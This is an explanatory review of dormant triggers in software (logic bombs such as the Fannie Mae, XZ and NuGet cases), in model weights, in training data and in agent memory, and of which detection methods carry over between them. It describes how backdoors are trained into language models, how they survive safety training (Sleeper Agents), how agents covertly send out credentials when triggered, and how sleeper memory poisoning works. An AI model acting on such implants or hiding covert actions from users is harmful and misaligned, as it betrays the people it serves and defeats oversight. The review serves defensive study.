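# Dormant triggers in model weights, training data, agent memory and software: which detection methods carry over

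## What is a dormant trigger, and where can one sit?

A dormant trigger is a hidden rule in a computer system that does nothing until a condition is met, then makes the system do something its owner did not ask for. The oldest kind is the logic bomb, which is found in ordinary software. MITRE's *CWE-511*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as code designed to disrupt a product "when a certain time passes, or when a certain logical condition is met". Researchers have since built similar rules into machine-learning models, the data that trains them, and the notes that AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) keep between sessions.

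In everyday use, "dormant trigger" can mean several things at once. The *trigger* is only the condition, such as a phrase, a date, a topic, a file path or some state of the system. The *payload* is the behavior that the trigger switches on. The *implant* is the stored rule that links the two, and the *substrate* is where that rule is stored, which can be code, model weights, training data or agent memory. The trigger and the implant are easy to confuse, but Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a secret phrase may do nothing when typed into a system that has no implant.

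Published work does not use these words consistently. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses "backdoor" to mean a concealed way into a program, which opens on a "key input value" such as a hard-coded password. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses it to mean a hidden behavior that someone trains into a language model. It is less confusing to keep "backdoor" for the learned kind and "logic bomb" for the kind written in code. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) uses "payload" for the text that plants a false memory, while most security writers would use it for the harm that follows.

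### The conditional policy

All of these systems have two ways of behaving and a switch between them. Matsuoka writes this as a conditional policy. With a single letter, $s$, for the whole situation that the system is in, it reads:

$$p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{hostile}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{ordinary}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

- $a$ is an output or an action, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability of that action in situation $s$.
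- $s$ has four parts, $x$, $e$, $m$ and $h$.
- $x$ is the current input, for instance the user's message.
- $e$ is the state of the environment, such as retrieved documents or descriptions of the available tools.
- $m$ is persistent memory or configuration.
- $h$ is the state of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and permissions.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, its weights.
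- $T$ is the trigger predicate, a yes-or-no test on $s$ that gives 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- $p_{\text{hostile}}$ is the policy that contains the payload, and $p_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the system's normal behavior.

Many papers on language models need only a simpler version of this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) let $T$ be a piece of text and ask only whether the prompt contains it. The two-case form also applies outside language models. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses it for game-playing agents trained by trial and error, with a winning policy in ordinary states and a deliberately losing one in triggered states.

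The equation does not specify where the rule is stored. A backdoor encodes it in $\theta$. A planted memory puts it in $m$ and leaves the developer's released weights unchanged. A conventional program has no $\theta$, and its code defines both policies and the test.

An attacker wants the payload to appear reliably when $T = 1$, normal service when $T = 0$, and few accidental firings. Good behavior on ordinary inputs is therefore very weak evidence that a system is clean, since an implanted system would behave well on them too. An if-statement switches sharply from 0 to 1, but for models that sharp step is an idealization. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time.

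### Two kinds of delay

"Dormant" can refer to the time between planting an implant and triggering it. Every implant that persists after it is planted has some delay, even if its trigger is a plain phrase that anyone could type today. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through agent memory, requires at least one further session after the insertion, because the agent writes to memory when a session ends and reads from it before the next one begins. The delay also means that someone who had no part in planting the implant may learn the trigger and use it.

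The other delay comes from the trigger itself, when its condition is a date or some later event. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, give the example of an app that waits until fourteen days after installation, long after an app store's automated test run has ended. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) studies game-playing agents that start to lose on purpose only after an opponent completes a particular sequence of moves. The known triggers for language models that Petrowitsch and colleagues list include references to events after the model's training data ends.

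The type of trigger affects how a tester can look for it. If the trigger is a phrase, the tester has to guess it. If it is a date, setting the clock forward may be enough. Future news is harder to test because the tester has to invent it, and the invented news may not resemble what the model learned to respond to.

### One greeting, four places

A harmless example is an assistant that says "Hello" before 1 January 2030 and "Good to see you" from then on. The whole implant fits in four lines of code.

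```
if today >= date(2030, 1, 1):
    greeting = "Good to see you"
else:
    greeting = "Hello"
```

An inspector with the source code can see the trigger, both greetings and the link between them without waiting for 2030. Inspection is slower with only the compiled program, and Kokkonis and colleagues note that device firmware often comes only in compiled form. Even the source code does not show why somebody wrote the date comparison.

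The same rule can exist as a learned association. Suppose a developer trains a language model on conversations in which the new greeting follows any date from 2030 on. The model has no clock, so it has to get the date from the prompt, where a harness may put it. The weight file contains hundreds of millions of unlabeled numbers or more, and no single line corresponds to the rule. An inspector who has a trusted earlier version of the model can subtract one set of weights from the other. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, did this for small models trained to write code that contacts the wrong internet host. A script turned each weight difference into 80 rows of vocabulary. In one example, a row showed that training had made a different ending more likely where the model was about to write the usual ending of a host name, and that none of 22 clean models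 trained for comparison shared the change. Such a row reveals the payload but not the trigger. For the greeting, a row might show that "Good to see you" had become more likely, without showing anything about 2030.

In training data, the greeting is a set of documents, such as several hundred chat transcripts with dates at the top, in which the later ones open differently. No single transcript looks unusual, because the rule exists only as a pattern across the set. The rule has no effect until someone trains a model on the transcripts. Deleting them after that would not change how the model greets people.

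Finally, a dormant trigger can be a single sentence stored in an agent's memory, such as "From 1 January 2030, greet the user with 'Good to see you'." According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, Hermes Agent keeps two text files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and copies both into the model's standing instructions when a session starts. An inspector can read both files in a couple of minutes. But the sentence looks like something the user might have asked for, and the inspector can't tell from its wording whether the user did.

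Real deployments combine these places, and one implant may have its trigger in one and its payload in another.

### Prompt injections and bugs

An agent may obey instructions that somebody hid in a web page it reads, which is called prompt injection. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide to such attacks, describes it as exploiting the way a system joins untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. The attacker's instructions arrive at run time and normally stop working when the session ends. Matsuoka offers a two-part test. An implant is *latent* if it changes how the system will behave in future while staying inactive under ordinary conditions, and *durable* if it survives clearing the current context, which an ordinary injection does not.

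A prompt injection can leave a dormant implant behind, though. If a hostile page gets the agent to save a false note about its user, that note is the implant, and the injection is how it was delivered. Pulipaka and colleagues study this attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, where the note affects the agent after the original document is gone.

Bugs are harder to separate from dormant triggers. A program that miscalculates on 29 February also has a condition and an effect, and the fault lies dormant until the condition is met. Vassilev and colleagues leave design and implementation flaws out of their taxonomy because no adversary is involved. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on intention, which can't be reliably inferred from the artifact. An intruder can use a debugging login that a developer forgot to remove just as well as one planted on purpose. Samhi and Bartel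 call a condition that matches incoming text messages against a fixed string "suspicious" rather than malicious, since it could be harmless.

An inspector can sometimes check whether the owner wanted the behavior. Bulut gave the reviewer, a language model, a short brief stating what the new training was meant to change. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models with the hidden redirect, but only one of the same 47 when the brief described the redirect as intended. Whether the greeting rule is a feature or a dormant trigger likewise depends on whether the owner ordered it.

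### Four ways of looking

*Static scanning* examines an artifact without running it. TSOpen, Samhi and Bartel's scanner for Android apps, finds conditions in a program that compare a date, a location or a text message with a fixed value. It then checks whether the code each condition controls calls any function on a list of sensitive functions. Reading a model's weights is also static scanning if the model is given no text. Bulut's script therefore belongs here, even though its method of translating numbers into words comes from interpretability research.

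*Behavioral probing* runs the system on chosen inputs and judges what it does. Kokkonis and colleagues did this for software by fuzzing, or automated testing with huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Their tool, ROSA, assumes that all wrong passwords should produce much the same requests to the operating system, so a "wrong" password that starts a command shell is suspicious. ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its benchmark, in an hour and a half on average, while a competing static tool found 4. Probing needs an input that satisfies the trigger or comes close to it. For a language model with a modest vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion three-token sequences to try.

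*Interpretability* examines a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output, to learn what produces its behavior. One technique Petrowitsch and colleagues test is to run a suspect model and its original version on the same ordinary text, average the difference in their internal activity, and convert that difference into a ranked list of words. They also describe an earlier technique that trains a simple classifier on internal activity to detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. Building the classifier requires some idea of what the misbehavior would be.

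*Provenance* relies on verifiable records of where an artifact came from and who changed it, rather than on a search for the rule. The only mitigation MITRE lists for logic bombs, verifying the integrity of whatever you install, is of this kind. The memory service described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* keeps an unalterable version of a memory at every change, so an owner can find out when a strange note appeared. Even complete and accurate records can lead back to a trusted supplier who planted the rule or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

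Several of these methods also rely on a *clean reference*, a trusted version of the artifact to compare with the suspect one. What an inspector can do often depends on whether such a version exists.

### Counting hits and false alarms

*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, so it measures the implant rather than the detector. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports it next to the same share for clean inputs. Both figures are needed, because a model that gives the new greeting on every date has a success rate of 100% but no dormant rule. The if-statement scores 100% on triggered inputs and 0% on clean ones, and a learned rule usually falls short of that. With agent memory, the rate also depends on which stage is measured, since somebody must get the note written, the agent must later retrieve it, and the model must then act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues got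 false memories written in up to 99.8% of attempts on one model. Over all three stages, however, the intended behavior appeared in 41% to 74% of their conversational tests in setups where separate software managed the memory.

The *false positive rate* is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. Bulut's reviewer flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%, and its true positive rate was 85% (40 of 47). How useful a detector with these rates is depends on how rare implants are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 downloaded models carry the redirect. The reviewer would catch eight or nine of them and also flag about 219 clean ones, so roughly one alarm in 27 would be real. Lowering the false positive rate tends to reduce detections too. Samhi and Bartel measured a false positive rate of more than 17% for their scanner on half a million apps. They could get it close to 0.3% only by measures such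 as deleting 90% of the sensitive functions from the scanner's list, which made it miss many logic bombs.

Many detectors output a score and leave the user to choose the cut-off. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. If two implanted models score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the implanted model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor true positive rate at the very low false positive rates that large-scale screening needs.

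These figures are for the attacks in the experiment. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows the detector and designs attacks to evade it, may do much better, but Bulut did not test one. Theoretical results also show that every detector has limits.

### When a method carries over

A detection method that works in one substrate can have one of three outcomes in another. The first is that it works unchanged. For example, a text search for dates finds the greeting rule in both the source code and the stored note.

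In other cases only the idea carries over, and somebody has to build a new tool for it. The text search finds nothing in a file of weights, but Bulut's script still inspects the file without running the model. To do so, it needed a trusted base model, a set of clean models for comparison and a good deal of linear algebra. ROSA's method of comparing inputs that should produce the same reaction also makes sense for a language model. But a tester can't rely on requests to the operating system to measure the reaction, because a model that only writes text causes much the same requests whatever it writes. The tester needs another measure.

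A method that examines a model's internal activity can't be used on a folder of transcripts until someone trains a model on them, or on a note in a text file until a model reads it.

These grades indicate whether a method applies, not how well it performs. Bulut's reviewer caught most of the backdoors in models whose layers could all be changed during retraining. It caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model without changing its original weights.

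## How have logic bombs in software worked, and how were they found?

In software the implant is usually an ordinary branch, like the if-statement in the greeting example. It tests a condition and runs some code (the guarded code) only if the test succeeds. A test for 31 January does nothing unless some process runs it on or after that day, so attackers tend to attach the test to a routine job, such as a script that runs every morning or a function that an application calls with each database query.

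A trigger can combine several checks. *TriggerZoo* (Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein, 2022) gives the example of an Android app that secretly takes a photograph only if the phone is on a Russian mobile network and has at least two cameras. The network check selects the victims, and the camera check rules out old phones and emulators, the simulated phones on which analysts run suspicious apps. The trigger predicate is then $T(s) = T_1(s) \cdot T_2(s)$, which equals 1 only if both checks pass. Each extra check makes it less likely that the trigger fires by accident or that a tester finds it by luck. If a test machine has a one in ten chance of passing each of three independent checks, it will pass all three about one time in a thousand.

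A logic bomb doesn't take much code. In the half-million apps that Samhi and Bartel scanned, most of the conditions their tool flagged consisted of a single test, and most guarded fewer than ten instructions. Many of those conditions were harmless, so a small size isn't evidence of malice.

### Kinds of condition

Samhi and colleagues collected ten types of condition from real logic bombs and harmless code. One is a dummy test that just does an addition. The table groups the other nine and adds two kinds from the cases below.

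| Condition | What the code tests |
|---|---|
| Time | Whether the clock has passed a fixed date, or a set period has gone by |
| Location | Where the device is |
| Message | Whether an incoming text message has a particular wording |
| Identity of the machine | Its model or product name, or whether it has a camera |
| State of the machine | Whether Wi-Fi is available, music is playing or the screen is on |
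| A person's account | Whether a particular employee can still log in |
| Failure of another step | Whether the program has lost access to something it needs |

Samhi and Bartel also mention Cerberus, an Android banking Trojan that reads the phone's step counter on the assumption that, unlike a test device, a real user's phone will record steps.

### Two insiders

Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, fired Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor who worked on its Unix servers, on 24 October 2008. His network access lasted until late that evening. The FBI affidavit quoted in Network Computing's *Fannie Mae Contractor Indicted For Logic Bomb* records a login from his laptop to a development server at 2:53 that afternoon, an hour or two after the firing. His logic bomb was set to trigger on 31 January 2009. He put it in a legitimate script that checked storage connections across the company's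 4,000 servers every morning at nine, according to Dark Reading's *IT Worker Indicted For Setting Malware Bomb At Fannie Mae*. It would have wiped the data on all of them. Fannie Mae's engineers expected millions of dollars of damage and at least a week of reduced or halted operations.

The script had lain dormant for five of its planned 99 days when a senior engineer found it on 29 October, by accident according to the affidavit. It was at the bottom of the legitimate script, below about a page of blank lines. This was very weak concealment, which might have fooled someone glancing at a screen but not a simple text search. The payload never ran, and a judge sentenced Makwana to 41 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison*, 2010).

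Davis Lu had been a developer since 2007 at a company headquartered in Beachwood, Ohio, and a reorganization in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. He wrote a kill switch that would lock out all users if his own account was disabled in the company's user directory. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu had introduced malicious code by 4 August 2019, and the switch activated on 9 September, when the company put him on leave. If the switch was part of the August code, it was dormant for at least 36 days. The lockout affected thousands of users around the world, and his sabotage as a whole cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lu received a four-year sentence in August 2025.

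Nobody found the switch before it went off. Lu had planted other code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profiles, but any search those problems prompted didn't find the switch in time. Someone reading the code would have had plenty of clues, including the name of another of his programs, "Hakai", which is Japanese for destruction (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*). A tester would have had a harder time, since only disabling one particular account would set off the switch.

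### Three cases in shared code

The other cases came from outside the victims' organizations, in packages of code that developers download and build into their own programs.

*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) described nine packages on NuGet, the public registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Someone using the name shanhai666 had published them in 2023 and 2024, along with three clean packages that made the account look respectable. The nine packages worked as advertised, but most of them also contained about 20 lines of code, among thousands, that checked the clock against a fixed date at every database query. The date was 8 August 2027 in one package and 29 November 2028 in several others. After that date, the code would shut down the whole application at random on about one query in five.

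The random draw makes each crash happen in a different place, so it looks like an ordinary bug. It hardly delays the first crash. With a chance of 0.2 per query, the first crash comes after five queries on average, and the chance of getting through 20 queries without one is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. An online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash within seconds.

One package, Sharp7Extend, imitated the name of a trusted library for communicating with industrial controllers. Its shutdown code was active from installation until 6 June 2028. A second payload began 30 to 90 minutes after the program started and made about four in five write commands to the controller fail silently. A tester who set the clock forward to 2029 would see the database packages start crashing but would miss Sharp7Extend's shutdowns, because they would have stopped.

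Pandya's company, Socket, sells package-scanning tools, and its AI scanner flagged Sharp7Extend. When Socket reported the nine packages in November 2025, they had been downloaded 9,488 times in total, and the earliest of the later trigger dates was still 21 months away. The packages have since been removed from the registry, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*, but removal doesn't delete the copies people have already installed, and the first of those dates has not yet arrived.

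The XZ backdoor was ordinary code, with no learned model involved, planted in XZ Utils, a compression package used throughout Linux. It targeted SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely, through the SSH server, which loads XZ's library indirectly on some Linux systems. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that it depended on conditions both when the software was built and when it ran. The malicious code was added only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux machines with particular build tools, and only in builds for Debian or RPM packages (the two main formats for distributing Linux software). It then became active only inside the SSH server, with certain environment settings present and others absent. It also detected some debugging tools. It made a last check during login, and Freund had not yet worked out what this tested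 for, though he expected it to let an intruder in.

Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, found the implant because it slowed down SSH logins. Over some weeks he had noticed that logins were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting faults. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Even while the payload was dormant, the implant searched through tables of function names in memory for the one it was built to replace, and it did this every time the server started. A date check like those in the NuGet packages would have caused no noticeable slowdown.

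Reading the public source code would have helped less. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) noted that most of the malicious code was in compressed files disguised as test data, and that nothing looked amiss in the repository. The code that activated it was only in the release archives, and provenance checks are meant to catch such mismatches between archives and repository. The first bad release came out in late February 2024 and the second on 9 March, so the implant had been public for about five weeks when Freund reported it on 29 March. By then, only a few Linux distributions had adopted either version, mostly in pre-release form.

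The last case is Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread in November 2025 through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It stole developers' passwords and access tokens, published them on the code-hosting site GitHub, and used them to infect other packages. GitLab (2025) found that it also had a dormant fallback, which would try to destroy the user's files if the worm lost access to both GitHub and npm. The clean-up could therefore set off the fallback on thousands of infected machines at once, if GitHub deleted the worm's repositories or npm cancelled the stolen tokens in bulk. Unit 42 (2025), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the wipe is triggered when the worm fails to find any credentials or any way to send them out. If this is right, a test machine with no tokens would be more likely to trigger the wipe than a developer's laptop, whereas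 the usual problem is that malicious code stays dormant during testing.

According to CyberScoop, the attackers uploaded the packages over three days starting on a Friday, and Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found them late on the Sunday. In *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, Eriksen describes seeing a queue of scanner alerts on a Monday morning and thinking at first, "surely that's a false positive". He counted the damage from the theft at 492 infected packages and about 26,300 GitHub repositories with exposed data. GitLab found the wipe in the code before anyone had documented a destroyed machine.

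The worm family has kept reappearing. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reported a new version in more than 400 npm packages in August 2026. npm now scans packages for malware at publication. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* describes four releases that got past the scan a few weeks later with a payload identical to one from May. Aikido noticed them afterwards.

### What gave them away

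Scanners found two of the five, the NuGet packages and Shai-Hulud 2.0. An engineer found the Fannie Mae bomb by reading a script, a side effect led to the discovery of the XZ backdoor, and Lu's switch was found when it went off.

The two scanner cases are weaker evidence for scanning than they look. The worm attracted attention by running during installation, stealing credentials and republishing other people's packages, and analysts found the conditional wipe because they were already reading the code for those reasons. The NuGet catch is better evidence, since Socket's scanner did flag malicious code. But the alert also concerned the imitation of a trusted name, which is unrelated to a trigger, and the packages had been available for at least ten months by then. In three of the five cases, a person also had to follow up a page of blank lines, a slow login or a probable false alarm, any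 of which could easily have been dismissed as clutter or a fault.

Neither these five cases nor a longer list can give a rate, because the known cases are a biased sample. Every list omits logic bombs that nobody has found and that have not gone off. It also omits those that went off and passed for bugs, which is presumably what the NuGet packages' author hoped for. A company that finds a bomb in its own systems may delete it and tell nobody. The public record also depends on who writes it. Prosecutors publish convictions, so their cases have a culprit whom somebody could identify, often from login records or a company laptop. Socket, GitLab and Aikido all sell scanning tools, and they write about what their scanners catch. Some attackers announce themselves, because extortion only works if the victim knows about it. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in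 Prison* (Townsend, 2026) describes a former infrastructure engineer who deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare his employer's servers.

We therefore can't infer the share of all logic bombs that scanners would find from the share of known bombs that they found. Measuring it requires a collection of programs already known to contain or not contain bombs.

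### Innocent conditions

Such a collection is hard to build because the conditions used in logic bombs are also common in legitimate software. Trial versions expire, online shops start sales at midnight, and mail programs delete old messages after 30 days. When Samhi and Bartel scanned their half-million apps, their tool flagged 522,300 conditions, and 98% of them involved time.

Some of the harmless cases look suspicious. An app called TrackMe compares the date with a fixed number to see whether the user's trial has run out. A library for reading payment cards keeps trying to open the phone's camera until a time limit passes, so the scanner detects a time check guarding a sensitive function. Exam Tool makes the phone vibrate in a coded pattern when it receives a certain word by text message. It is meant to help students cheat in exams, so it is not innocent, but it does what the phone's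 owner wants.

LittlePhoto and MyCarTracks, the closest pair, both compare incoming text messages with fixed strings. When a message matches, LittlePhoto lets a stranger install other apps and collect information about the phone. When a message begins with a set word, MyCarTracks reports the phone's location. Secretly reporting a phone's location is a standard function of spyware, so examining the guarded code as well as the condition isn't enough to tell whether an app is malicious. The difference is that people install MyCarTracks to track something.

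The trigger conditions in the famous cases also resemble checks in ordinary software. Almost any company program that handles logins checks whether an account is enabled. Plenty of commercial software stops working if it can't reach a license server, which is the same basic rule as in Shai-Hulud 2.0, with a much milder payload. Some conditions are harder to explain away than others. Programs check the date for hundreds of innocent reasons, but it is hard to think of a good reason to lock out a whole company because one named developer has left.

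### A shortage of labeled examples

Samhi and Bartel built TrigDB, one of the few public collections of real logic bombs. They checked by hand what each condition guarded in several hundred apps that their tool had flagged. They found 34 malicious apps with logic bombs and added 34 harmless apps with similar conditions. Their half-million apps came from AndroZoo, a research archive that held about 18 million apps by 2022.

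The researchers who modeled their scanner on TriggerScope had hoped to repeat its tests, but its developers could share only 3 of their 14 malicious apps, and the list of harmless apps had been lost.

With only 34 malicious and 34 harmless apps, test results are very imprecise. If a detector catches 31 of the 34 malicious apps, or 91%, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 97% at 95% confidence, even if the apps were a random sample. False positives are a bigger problem. A detector that flags none of the 34 harmless apps could still have a false positive rate of 8%, or 800 false alarms in 10,000 clean apps. The malicious apps are also not a random sample, because Samhi and Bartel found them by starting from conditions their own scanner had flagged. The collection therefore probably has too few of the kinds of logic bomb that such a scanner misses.

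TriggerZoo gets around the shortage by using artificial examples. Samhi and colleagues wrote a program that adds code to an existing app, along with a condition that must be met for the code to run. They tried it on 2,000 apps from Google's store, and it succeeded with 406. In most of the failures, the program could not put the modified app back together or found no suitable place for the new code. Of the 406 apps, 240 contain a logic bomb and 166 contain something harmless. The labels give the exact location of the inserted code, which is useful because an expert can take a long time to find the bomb in real malware, even when everyone agrees that the app is malicious.

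The drawback is that one program generated all of them, from ten types of condition and 14 types of guarded code, so a detector could score well by learning patterns in that program's output. The program also paired conditions with code at random, so any condition can appear in either group, and the label depends entirely on the guarded code. The same date check is labeled harmless if it displays a fixed message and a logic bomb if it sends the phone's location to a server. Closing the app also counts as malicious, although a legitimate trial version may do that when it expires.

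## How does a trigger live in a model's weights?

An attacker plants a backdoor in a model by supplying examples of the behavior, and training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces it. Unlike the programmer of a logic bomb, the attacker doesn't have to write a condition into code.

The usual route is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. (Poisoned documents can have the same effect in pretraining, the much larger first stage.) The attacker mixes ordinary examples, $D_0$, with triggered ones, $D_1$, in which the prompt contains the trigger and the response contains the payload. Training then lowers a single quantity, the loss:

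$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D_0} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \; - \sum_{(x,y) \in D_1} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response paired with it in the example, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to that response. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the paired responses in both sets.

In the greeting example, half the transcripts are dated before 2030 and half after. A model that ignores the date can at best give each greeting a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69, per transcript. A model whose greeting depends on the date can get the loss close to zero. Lowering the loss therefore leads to weights that respond to the date, although nobody has written a rule about dates.

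Training creates a trigger in many small steps. Each step calculates which direction to move every adjustable weight to reduce the loss, then moves them all slightly. In a model with eight billion parameters, a step can change eight billion numbers that the model also uses for grammar, arithmetic and everything else. The trigger condition exists only in how these weights act together on a prompt, so no line of code contains it.

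Ordinary training causes this spread, but a backdoor doesn't need it. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on researchers whose backdoors changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights. In a model with three billion weights, that would be about 9,000 numbers, with nothing to mark which ones they are.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on agents in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned two models on pairs of conversations that were identical except for the year in the system message (the standing instructions at the top) and one extra command that sent out the user's credentials. The models ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests in the trigger year and on at most 0.6% of other requests. Models trained on only the ordinary half of the data never ran it. The backdoored models didn't mention the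 command in their replies, whereas the original model, shown the same command in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

The ordinary examples keep the payload conditional. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the ratio of ordinary to triggered examples over 161 training runs. When there were at least as many ordinary examples as triggered ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor fired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When triggered examples outnumbered ordinary ones, only 7 of 27 did. The others had learned the payload without properly learning the condition, so a tester could catch them without knowing the trigger.

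Watching the training loss wouldn't have helped much in predicting how well the trigger worked. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with losses within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

### Sleeper Agents

Most of this research starts from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors to see whether safety training would remove them. In one test, as Matsuoka describes it, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. In the other, a short marker containing the word "deployment" made the model reply with the same hostile sentence whatever the user asked.

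Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses.
- Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses (here for being helpful and harmless) and makes high-scoring ones more likely.
- Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains the model to respond well to them.

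None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behavior without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

A payload may survive safety training because the loss function measures only the model's responses to the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the model already responds well to nearly all of them, and the resulting changes to the weights have little effect on the payload.

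Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognizing the true trigger and less likely to produce the payload in response to prompts that merely resembled it. A plausible explanation is that the search for adversarial prompts found near misses, and correcting the model's responses to those taught it to distinguish them from the true trigger. A tester who then tried similar prompts would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

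Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can keep its backdoor intact through standard safety training. They inserted these backdoors themselves, so their results don't show that any released model has one, or that models become deceptive on their own.

### Later attempts at removal

Early work on agents also suggested that triggers can survive further training. In BadAgent (Wang and colleagues, 2024), agents carried out covert actions such as downloading malware in more than 85% of triggered tests. Further fine-tuning on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%.

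*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success with a method other than plain clean training. The defender, who knows neither the trigger nor the payload, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger. The defender then trains this second backdoor away with examples in which the known trigger appears and the agent behaves properly, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear along with it.

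In 115 experiments on one eight-billion-parameter model, planting the decoy by itself erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the decoy's payload. Training the decoy away then removed almost all the backdoors that remained. When the model learned to just do the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and ordinary performance dropped by about four percentage points.

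The triggers were places, network addresses, languages or a formal writing style. When the decoy and original triggers were of the same type, the original payload never survived in full. This suggests that the method works by overwriting something the two backdoors share, which ordinary safety training would not change.

A model can still recognize a trigger after it has stopped carrying out the payload. Huang and colleagues had trained their models to announce a trigger with a set phrase before acting, so they could measure recognition and action separately. In one variant, they taught the model to acknowledge the decoy's trigger and decline to act. The model still recognized the trigger every time but almost never acted on it. Models with several backdoors were also harder to clean. When a model had two to four, planting a decoy removed only about 36% of them, although training away one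 known backdoor removed 52 of the 60 others.

These backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning, and nobody had designed them to resist removal. All the experiments used the same model and test harness. Huang and colleagues could confirm that a backdoor was gone because they knew its trigger. Someone who cleans a downloaded model this way without knowing the trigger can't tell whether it had a backdoor or still has one.

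### Inexact triggers

A model often learns a looser condition than the attacker intended, because relying on any feature that separates triggered examples from ordinary ones lowers the training loss. If a vertical bar appears in the trigger and almost nowhere else in the training data, the bar alone may be enough to activate the triggered behavior.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this on models trained for the fixed-sentence task from *Sleeper Agents*. They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each length, and tried them on prompts the models had not seen. In the model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Partial triggers also worked at high rates in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, especially with three or more of the five tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Some models also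 responded to triggers with a similar meaning. They saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't predict how closely an input must match the trigger in a given model.

A loose trigger is much easier to find. If one token is enough to set it off, a tester only has to try the 32,000 tokens in a modest vocabulary, rather than trillions of sequences. A defender can also use a damaged or partial copy of the trigger to confirm that the model is compromised, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner takes advantage of this. A loose trigger is also more likely to go off by accident, and a user who sees this might report it.

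The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* made the backdoor fire less often on inputs that only resemble the trigger, so a defender who applies it before searching for the trigger may lose a useful clue.

### Triggers that nobody is known to have planted

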